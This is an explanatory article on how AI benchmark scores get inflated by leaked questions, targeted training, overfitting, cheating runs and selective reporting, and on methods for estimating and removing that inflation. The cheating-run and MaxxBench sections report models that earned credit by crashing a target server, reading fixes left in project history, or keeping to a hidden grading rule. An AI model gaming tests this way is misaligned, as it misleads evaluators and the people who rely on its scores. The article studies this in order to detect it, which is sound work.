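# Correcting AI benchmark scores for gaming, contamination and overfitting

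## What a benchmark score mixes together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. It can overstate what the model can do because the questions may have been in the training data, the developer may have trained the model on near-copies of them, or the model may have found the answers online during the test. Evaluators have tried several ways to estimate and remove this excess, but all of them are difficult because a score combines the effects of many factors in one number.

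Two well-known benchmarks show the range of tasks. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve open-source Python projects, and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines it in detail. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a social condition to the definition of a benchmark, which is that a research community has to adopt the tasks and the metric as its common framework for comparing methods. The underlying method is older than today's models, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) traces it to the practice of splitting data into a training set and a test set. Developers can use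 the training set however they like, and the test set then shows how the model handles new material, provided that the model was not exposed to it earlier.

Scores matter because people act on them. Companies use them in advertising. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that SWE-bench Verified became a standard metric in announcements of leading models, and Wohnig and colleagues cite reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) notes that scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm in research depends largely on beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

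Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long shortage of AI funding. A neural network's win on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark in 2012 helped end the shortage.

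Scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. There, an inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is and may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

Because so much depends on benchmark scores, developers optimise for them. Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. In Marilyn Strathern's more familiar wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the underlying capability, and that optimising for the benchmark weakens this correlation.

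### Five sources of inflation

Capability here means how well a model would do on new tasks of the kind the benchmark represents. Inflation is the part of the score that would not carry over to those tasks, and it has at least five sources.

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one problem from the HumanEval programming test, then wrote out the next four with their reference solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". Inflation is the effect of contamination on the score. It can range from nothing to the whole score, because the model might have solved the leaked problems anyway.

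A developer can also use *targeted training*, informally called benchmaxxing, which means training a model on material made to resemble a benchmark without using its actual test questions. For example, a developer might generate thousands of word problems on the template of a mathematics test, with new names and numbers. The usual symptom is a score that falls when the tasks are altered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats such an experiment on 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops do not establish the cause, because a model that had memorised the original solutions would also score lower, and some of the altered tasks may be harder.

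*Overfitting by feedback* occurs when developers choose among models or settings by their scores on the same test, so that the winner partly fits the quirks of that test. It requires no special training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how repeated evaluation and tuning leak information from the benchmark into development decisions. Suppose a team builds twenty variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 75%, and runs each once on a 198-question test. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the variants' chance errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score nearly 81% on average, even though its true success rate is still 75%.

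In a *cheating run*, the model gets credit during the test by looking up the answer or exploiting the scoring. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the test logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found both kinds. On one benchmark, models were supposed to break into a server through a particular security flaw, but some crashed the server instead, and the grader accepted it. At least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark showed a success achieved by cheating, compared with a few tenths of a percent on two others. Looking up answers can affect scores much more when a test is badly set up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because it read the fixes in the projects' later history, which was still in the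 test environment.

(The vocabulary is unsettled. Hamin and Edelman call such lookups "solution contamination". Since the answer reaches the model during the test and need never have been in its training data, they belong with cheating runs.)

The last source is *selective reporting*, in which a developer tests many variants or many benchmarks and publishes only the best results, such as the three most flattering scores from ten benchmarks. This changes neither the model nor the run. As in the example of the twenty variants, the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. A laboratory that tests twenty variants, releases the one with the highest score and publishes only that score has both selected a model by its score and reported selectively, so the two sources can't be cleanly separated.

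### How far the harness moves a score

Scores can also change without any inflation, because they depend on the software that runs the test. This software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model the task and tools, controls when the run stops and grades the result. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The effect of setup was far smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a plain question-and-answer test. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on it with an open OpenAI model and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on so few questions.

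The cause is often mundane. Brand and Denain found that some models frequently failed to call the tools their harness offered, and each such failure counted as a failed task. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, after which the same models did significantly better, according to the method notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

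Hardware also affects the score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power, and the scores under the tightest and loosest limits differed by 6 points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score stayed within noise. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before, for instance by installing large software packages that had previously needed too much memory. Anthropic advises scepticism towards leads of under 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

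Researchers still disagree about how much the harness affects scores in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. Their strongest evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it moved from that harness to Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a smaller controlled comparison of two models on 50 tasks, using three open-source harnesses. Each model's pass rate differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses, though the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The two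 results are compatible because leaderboard comparisons include harnesses that developers have polished for their own models, and those are likely to show the widest gaps.

A good harness raises a model's score by letting it do work it could not otherwise do. A customer who uses the same harness gets the benefit on new tasks, so the gain is not in itself inflation. It becomes inflation when someone tunes the harness to the test, which Epoch AI warns is a risk of customising the harness for each model. Readers can also mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models.

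More questions will not cure that error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express the reliability of a model ranking as a fraction:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(nh)]

V stands for variance, n for the number of tasks and h for the number of harnesses. The first term measures differences between models that persist across conditions, and the others measure advantages that depend on the particular tasks or harnesses. As n grows, two of the error terms approach zero, but the harness term shrinks only with more harnesses. In the study's data, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves.

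### One equation and too many unknowns

With the harness fixed, the simplest way to write down a score is as a sum:

S = C + L + T + F + X + R + ε

S is the published score, and C is the model's capability in that harness. L is the inflation from leaked items, T from targeted training, F from overfitting through feedback, X from cheating runs, and R from selective reporting. ε is the noise from the particular run and set of questions.

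One observation of S cannot determine the terms on the right. A score of 80 could come from a capability of 80 with no inflation, a capability of 60 with 20 points from leaked items, or many other combinations. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key.

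Repeating the test does not help much, because more runs and more questions of the same sort shrink only the random error, ε. On 100 tasks with a success rate of 80%, the standard error from this source is about 4 points. A model that has memorised the answers will keep producing them however often it is tested, so the average converges on the wrong score.

A more promising approach is to compare two scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares a model's benchmark performance with its "contamination-reduced ability", defined as its performance on an idealised set of questions with as little contamination as possible. The gap between the two scores includes all of the contamination, so there is no need to decide how to divide it. But the idealised questions do not exist, and a substitute set has to be as hard as the original, or the gap will also include a difference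 in difficulty.

An evaluator can also block a single source and see how far the score falls. The drop measures only what that block removes while all the other sources remain available.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks. It solves 60 unaided. It has memorised the answers to the other 20 it passes, and can also look them up during the test. An evaluator can prevent lookups by cutting off the network. Removing the effect of memorisation is harder, but we can imagine an otherwise identical model trained without the leaked answers.

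| Memorised answers | Lookup | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| available | available | 80 |
| removed | available | 80 |
| available | blocked | 80 |
| removed | blocked | 60 |

Closing either route alone leaves the score at 80, because the other route supplies the same 20 answers. The score falls to 60 only when both are closed. Each route therefore has an effect of zero when tested separately, although their joint effect is 20 points.

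So how much of the inflation is due to memory? Counting down from 80, the first route to go costs nothing and the second costs 20. Counting up from 60, the first route to open adds 20 and the second adds nothing. The answer depends on the order. In symbols, with m and k equal to 1 when memory and lookup are available and 0 when they are not, the score is

60 + 20m + 20k − 20mk

and the final term belongs to neither route. One can split the 20 points evenly by averaging over the two orders, but that is a bookkeeping convention. The experiment contains no fact that would make it right. The sum in the previous section has the same flaw: it gives each source a term of its own, and where sources overlap, those terms have no unique values even for someone who has run every possible experiment.

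The separate effects can also add up to more than the total inflation. A model might have memorised which website holds the answers to 20 tasks, but not the answers themselves. It then needs both its memory and the network, so removing either one lowers its score by 20 tasks. The separate effects add up to 40, twice the actual inflation. They add up to the total only when the sources act on different tasks, for example when ten answers are purely memorised and ten are purely looked up.

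This problem is common in coding tests. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it denies the model network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. These measures block ways of looking up the fix, but they don't stop the model from remembering it from training. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that all current models have trained on these public projects, including their later changes and bug reports. A score that stayed the same after such a measure could therefore mean that the model had never looked up fixes, or that it could remember them instead. Angulo and colleagues make a similar point in their taxonomy, which orders five kinds of contamination so that each survives the standard remedy for the one before it. A private test set, the most popular remedy, addresses only the first kind.

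Blocking a model's network access can also reduce its capability, because the model loses documentation it could legitimately use along with the benchmark answers. The resulting drop in score reflects some mixture of the two losses. Whether such a partial correction is still worth making depends on its drawbacks and on what the score is for.

Freshly written tasks whose answers are neither in the training data nor online avoid some of this, because a model can neither recall the answers from training nor look them up. However, an evaluator can't tell from these tasks which of the two had been possible before.

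### Learning or inflation

Preparing for a test is also a way of learning, so one often can't separate capability from preparation, although the discussion so far has assumed that one can. A pupil who works through ten years of past algebra papers learns the examiners' habits and also learns some algebra. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that human testing has long struggled with teaching to the test, coaching and the exposure of test items.

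*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that matched training data to particular benchmarks. When the data was matched only to Winogrande, a language-understanding test, the model also improved on a related test but got worse on tests of knowledge. Matching the data to a growing number of diverse benchmarks, after an initial plateau, steadily improved performance on benchmarks that had not been targeted. This second result is hard to call inflation because the gains carried over to other tests, yet the developer used the same method in both cases and only applied it more broadly in the second.

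Angulo and colleagues hold that prior exposure to answers counts as contamination only when it lets the model reach its score by some means other than the claimed capability. In their example, a private genetics test is built from published case reports that the model has read. A high score is valid for a hospital that wants to recall the published literature quickly, but inflated for one that wants help with patients whose condition no one has described. Hardy and colleagues make a similar distinction about the harness. They treat a model's good fit with a particular harness as signal for a buyer choosing the whole system, but as error for a researcher ranking models.

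Whether a benchmark score is inflated depends on the capability it is used to measure, as well as on how the model reached its answers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written code changes as if deciding whether to accept them. After an adjustment for how often the maintainers rejected the original human fixes, their acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. A company that wants code its engineers would accept should subtract that gap from the score, but the gap isn't inflation if the capability being measured is making failing tests pass.

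## GSM1k, a rewritten copy of a mathematics test

An evaluator who suspects an inflated score can write a second test to the same specification as the first, run the model on both, and treat the drop in score as the amount of inflation. The new questions did not exist when the developer trained the model, so the model can't have memorised them and nobody can have tuned it against them. The evaluator doesn't need to see the training data. However, the new test must be exactly as hard as the old one, and this has proved very difficult to achieve.

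### ImageNet, rebuilt

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that some of the reported progress was overfitting by feedback. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same years as the originals, and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object.

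Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. But the ranking hardly changed. The model in first place came third, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, which had won in 2012, was 64th on both lists.

To interpret the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three gaps. Written in terms of accuracy, A, the split is

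A(old test) − A(new test) = [A(old test) − A(old recipe)] + [A(old recipe) − A(new recipe)] + [A(new recipe) − A(new test)]

where A(old recipe) is the accuracy a model would have on an endless supply of images made in the original way. The first bracket is overfitting to the old test, the second is a difference in difficulty between the two recipes, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 new images, luck accounts for a point or so. One model's drop gives no way of dividing the rest between overfitting and difficulty.

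Comparing several models gives better evidence of whether overfitting caused a drop in scores. Recht and colleagues compared models' scores on the old ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests with their scores on new versions. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning against the old tests, so they should have lost the most if overfitting had caused the drop, but they lost slightly less than earlier models. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, although they could not exclude a kind of overfitting that raises every model's old score by the same amount.

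They also found that a small change in how images are selected can make a test harder. From one pool of correctly labelled Flickr images, they assembled three versions of the new test, which differed in how readily crowd workers had recognised the object. In the version where an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test. At 85% it was 3.2 points below, and at 93% it was 2.1 points above. The choice of images thus moved the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks after AlexNet.

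### Writing GSM1k

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, wrote a copy called GSM1k. A typical question is what price six shares bought at $40 each must reach for a profit of $24. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how they made the copy and what they found.

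Human annotators wrote the problems, under instructions not to use chatbots. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one with that number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, because arithmetic with large numbers is harder for models, which left 1,205 problems. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000 in total, or roughly $150 for each problem in the finished test.

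Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people who solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes averaged 4.36 from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But with so few people, the standard error of that difference is around 0.4 problems, assuming the two averages are independent, so GSM1k could be a good deal easier or somewhat harder.

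Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained only on data from before 2021, before GSM8k existed, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This is weaker evidence that the tests are equally hard than it seems, because the largest GPT-2 model got under 1% right on both, which is too few correct answers to tell whether one test is harder.

Human accuracy may be the wrong way to judge whether two versions of a test are equally hard for models. Recht and colleagues found no significant change in people's accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10, while the models lost 3 to 15 points.

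### The gaps in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, the newest from mid-2024. A few of them show the range:

| Model | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
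| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the day dropped very little. For a model that scores around 75%, the standard error on the drop is about 1.7 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. The 8-point drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but it probably overstates that model's inflation slightly because it is the largest of 63 noisy differences.

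Even the models with large drops could do the arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

Unlike the rebuilt ImageNet test, GSM1k changed the ranking of some models. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored a point higher than Llama-3-70B on GSM8k but 5 points lower on GSM1k.

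Some of the gaps depend on the evaluation harness. Zhang and colleagues used one fixed prompt, and their grader rejected correct answers in the wrong format, so several scores in the table are lower than those the developers published. Under that prompt, DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8k and 21.7% on GSM1k. Under an alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%. Its gap (GSM8k minus GSM1k) went from −3 points to 6, among the largest in the study. The broad pattern across model families held under both prompts, but a single model's gap is not reliable without a check that the grader could parse its answers.

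### Was it leakage?

A drop shows that something about the old test helped the model. To find out whether that was leaked items, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8k's test questions. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and tends to assign higher ones to text it has seen in training. Their measure is the average over a question,

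(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the pieces of text and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values on GSM8k tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.36 (the abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation), which is real but modest.

The exceptions show that leaked problems were neither necessary for a drop nor enough to cause one. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a rather low likelihood of generating the test. Its makers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8k without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had a high likelihood and almost no drop, even though their public training data contained a handful of GSM8k problems. Targeted training would also produce a drop, and so would choosing the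 final version of a model by its GSM8k score.

A drop near zero doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated either. Leading models may have been trained on cleaner data, or they may have been trained on the test questions but been able to solve new ones anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company had no obvious reason to clean the data for that model alone. Leakage of GSM8k has since become much easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base can write out 80% of the test questions with their answers.

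### A few points of difficulty

All of these readings assume that the old and new tests are equally hard. Suppose a model would score 80% on the old test without any inflation, and leaked items add 3 points, so that it scores 83%. The new test contains no leaked items, and its difficulty may be slightly off:

| New test | Score on new test | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| as hard as the old one | 80 | 3 |
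| 5 points harder | 75 | 8 |
| 5 points easier | 85 | −2 |

A 5-point mismatch between the two tests nearly triples the estimated inflation if it goes in one direction, and makes the estimate negative if it goes in the other. Neither the ImageNet team nor the GSM1k team could guarantee a match that close. Adding questions doesn't reduce the mismatch.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) shows how much a change in difficulty can lower scores. Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 programming problems, all of which the best model solved in Python and JavaScript. In five deliberately obscure programming languages, one of which has only eight commands, no model solved more than about 11%. They attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliarity, but also say that the languages are hard by design. It would be wrong to treat the whole drop of about 89 points as inflation in the Python scores.

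Comparing several models solves part of the problem. Suppose the new test is 5 points harder for every model, and three models have 0, 3 and 7 points of inflation. Their scores drop by 5, 8 and 12 points. Subtracting one drop from another cancels the difficulty, so we learn that the second model has 3 points more inflation than the first, and the third has 7 more. We don't learn that the first has none, because the drops would be identical if all three had 2 more points of inflation and the new test were only 3 points harder. The comparison can therefore correct the ranking but can't determine how much inflation each model has, a limitation that Recht and colleagues admitted in their own argument.

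The subtraction also assumes that a harder test costs every model the same number of points, and it usually doesn't. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, each classifier has a skill s, the difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the average difficulty rises just enough to take a 90% model down to 84%, it takes a 70% model down to 59%. The weaker model loses 11 points to the stronger model's 6, with no inflation in either. A reader who took the raw drops at face value would accuse the weaker model of gaming the test.

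The safest comparison is therefore between models that scored about the same on the old test, which is how Zhang and colleagues grouped them. Math-Shepherd and Llama-3-70B scored within a point of each other on that test, but Math-Shepherd dropped by 7.2 points on GSM1k and Llama-3-70B by 1.1. Any difference in difficulty between the tests should have affected both models about equally, so the 6-point gap between their drops is fairly good evidence that Math-Shepherd's old score was more inflated. The results are much weaker evidence of how much inflation the leading models shared.

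### MaxxBench and altered coding tasks

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Changing the numbers in a word problem gives endless versions, though Zhang and colleagues object that these cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, makes larger changes to coding tasks. It takes 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and changes what the program must do or the code the model starts from. One change requires lowercase filenames. MaxxBench also updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

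The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions in the same harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 13.3 points and Kimi-K3.1-Pro lost 15.8, around twice the largest drop in GSM1k. Memory of public bug fixes, the main worry with SWE-bench Verified, is a less likely cause here. Epoch AI notes that the company Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned. The models may still have trained on DeepSWE after its release, or on tasks made to resemble it.

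The altered tasks may also be harder. An additional requirement is one more thing to get wrong, and an unfamiliar starting point may take longer to understand. Subtracting one model's drop from the other's doesn't show whether inflation or difficulty is responsible, because the drops differ by only 2.5 points, or about two tasks out of 89. That difference is well within the noise, given four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. The replication gives no reason to think that either model's score is more inflated than the other's, and the shared drop of about 13 points could be due to inflation, difficulty or both.

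Altered tasks have an advantage over new ones because the evaluator can look at how the model failed. A model that ignores a new instruction and does what the old task required is probably relying on the old task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a report by Schaeffer and Räuker that Kimi K3.1 did this on another benchmark, keeping to a hidden grading rule after they had edited the task to contradict it. Counting such failures would give better evidence of inflation than the overall drop in score, since greater difficulty alone should produce errors of many kinds.

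### What a faithful copy can't detect

The closer a new test is to the old one, the better it matches in difficulty, but the more the same preparation raises scores on both. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8k, and this adds 6 points to its GSM8k score. GSM1k has the same style, the same four operations and the same number of steps, so the training may well add 6 points there too, in which case the drop from GSM8k to GSM1k would be zero.

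Those 6 points are fair if GSM8k is read as a test of short arithmetic word problems, but they are inflation if a buyer reads it as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general. GSM1k scores would be inflated in the same way. A test with a different format would detect more of this inflation but match GSM8k's difficulty less closely. MaxxBench is somewhere between these two approaches, because it keeps the software projects and changes the demands.

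A copy also wears out. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models reached 95%, whichever came sooner. Once the questions are public, developers can train on them as they could on the originals. (Withholding questions from the start is a method of its own, with its own difficulties.)

### Questions newer than the model

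Some benchmarks avoid repeated rewriting by drawing their questions from new material that is published anyway. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one came out, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Sharma and Chopra describe this rolling release as ruling out leakage by design. LiveBench applies the idea to more subjects and regularly replaces its questions, basing many on recent competitions, papers and news.

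The dates also let us correct for differences in difficulty. For example, one model might have training data up to March and another up to September. Say they score 70% and 72% on contest problems from January to March, and 58% and 68% on problems from April to September. The second model could have seen both sets, so its fall of 4 points is a rough measure of how much harder the later problems were. The first model fell by 12 points, so about 8 points of its earlier score may come from having seen those problems. This estimate assumes that the second model gained equally from exposure to both sets, and that harder problems lower both models' scores by about the same amount.

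It also depends on when the training data ends. A developer may give that date for the main body of the data and then keep training the model for months on newer material. Contest authors reuse ideas, so a problem with a new date may be an old one in different words. A model with network access during the test may find a solution that someone posted the day after the contest. Heavy training on old contest problems will also raise a model's score on new ones, as with GSM1k.

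Fresh questions are scarce too. For a model released last month, only a few dozen problems may be newer than its training data, and on 50 problems a score near 70% has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points. Waiting for more problems reduces the error, but by then the developer may have released a new model whose training data includes them.

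## Open base models and the removal of credit for leaked questions

A new test is expensive to write and may be harder or easier than the old one. An evaluator can instead keep the old test and discount the questions that leaked into a model's training data. This requires finding the leaked questions and estimating how the model would have done on them without the leak, and both steps are uncertain.

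### How evaluators find leaked questions

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training data for the text of the test. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. This method requires the training data, which most developers keep private, and it misses reworded or translated questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such filters on training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. On the CodeForces programming test, the best filter removed 6.5% of these examples. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all seven together removed 0.57%.

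An evaluator who lacks the training data can look for signs that the model memorized test questions, such as unusually high confidence in their exact wording, which the GSM1k paper measured. This requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Plainly worded questions are also easy to predict, so a model can be confident in their wording without having seen them.

Another sign of a leak is that the model can complete a question from its first half. Anyone who can send the model text can try this, but the second half is often easy to guess. If a problem begins with Ann having nine apples and eating two, most models will guess that it ends by asking how many are left. Guessing a hidden wrong option in a multiple-choice question is stronger evidence, because wrong options don't follow from the question. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites an experiment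 in which some commercial models did this.

Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a long random code, in every test file in case the questions leak. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the code, and evaluators can check whether a model can reproduce it, which no model could do by guessing. But people who copy questions to a website usually omit the code, and a developer can delete it and keep the questions.

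The strongest evidence that a test has leaked into a model's training data comes from letting the model keep writing after it answers a question, to see whether it produces other questions from the same test. This works best on a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant, but many companies never release their base models. An exact match is hard to explain without a leak, but a model that reproduces no other questions may still have trained on the test, perhaps in reworded form.

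*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* proposes an audit that could also catch reworded leaks. Several copies of a model each delete parts of a question, reword the rest and add irrelevant text, and another copy answers using only these damaged versions. The damage should not help, so a higher score than with the intact question suggests that the fragments triggered a memory. Several models showed such gains on a sample of 100 questions, but the gains could also arise because a copy works out part of the solution while rewording the question. According to a review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

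### Four models that recite their tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, applies verbatim continuation to four open base models and 20 benchmarks. Evaluators normally give a base model a few solved examples and a question, then cut it off after its answer. The researchers instead let the model keep writing and compared the extra text with the rest of the test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or passage, and the reference answer word for word, ignoring capitalization and spacing. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count.

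Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one question from OpenBookQA, a science test, and then wrote out the next 15 questions in order, 14 of them exactly. None of these 15 was in the prompt.

The researchers then computed an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as answered wrong and keeps the total number of questions the same. The table gives the share of leaked questions on five of the benchmarks and the average score over all 20 before and after the adjustment.

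| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, leaked (%) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA, leaked (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K, leaked (%) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main, leaked (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MATH-500, leaked (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

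ERNIE drops from first place to last. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but this doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

### What ERNIE would have scored without the leak

On GSM8K, ERNIE solved 91.2% of the problems and recited 80.1% of them. Its Anti-Hack score of 17.2% counts only correct solutions to the 19.9% of problems it did not recite. It therefore solved about 86.4% of the problems it did not recite (17.2/19.9), compared with 92.4% of those it did (74.0/80.1).

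Let q be the percentage of the recited problems that ERNIE would have solved without the leak. If the other problems are clean, its score without the leak would have been

17.2 + 0.801q

and each way of treating the leaked problems amounts to a guess about q:

| Treatment of leaked problems | Assumed q (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark them all wrong | 0 | 17.2 |
| Leave them out | 86.5 | 86.5 |
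| Keep the raw score | 92.4 | 91.2 |

The first assumption is not believable as an estimate, because a model that solves 86.5% of the other problems would not fail all of these. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls the Anti-Hack score conservative, and on GSM8K it is best read as a rough lower limit.

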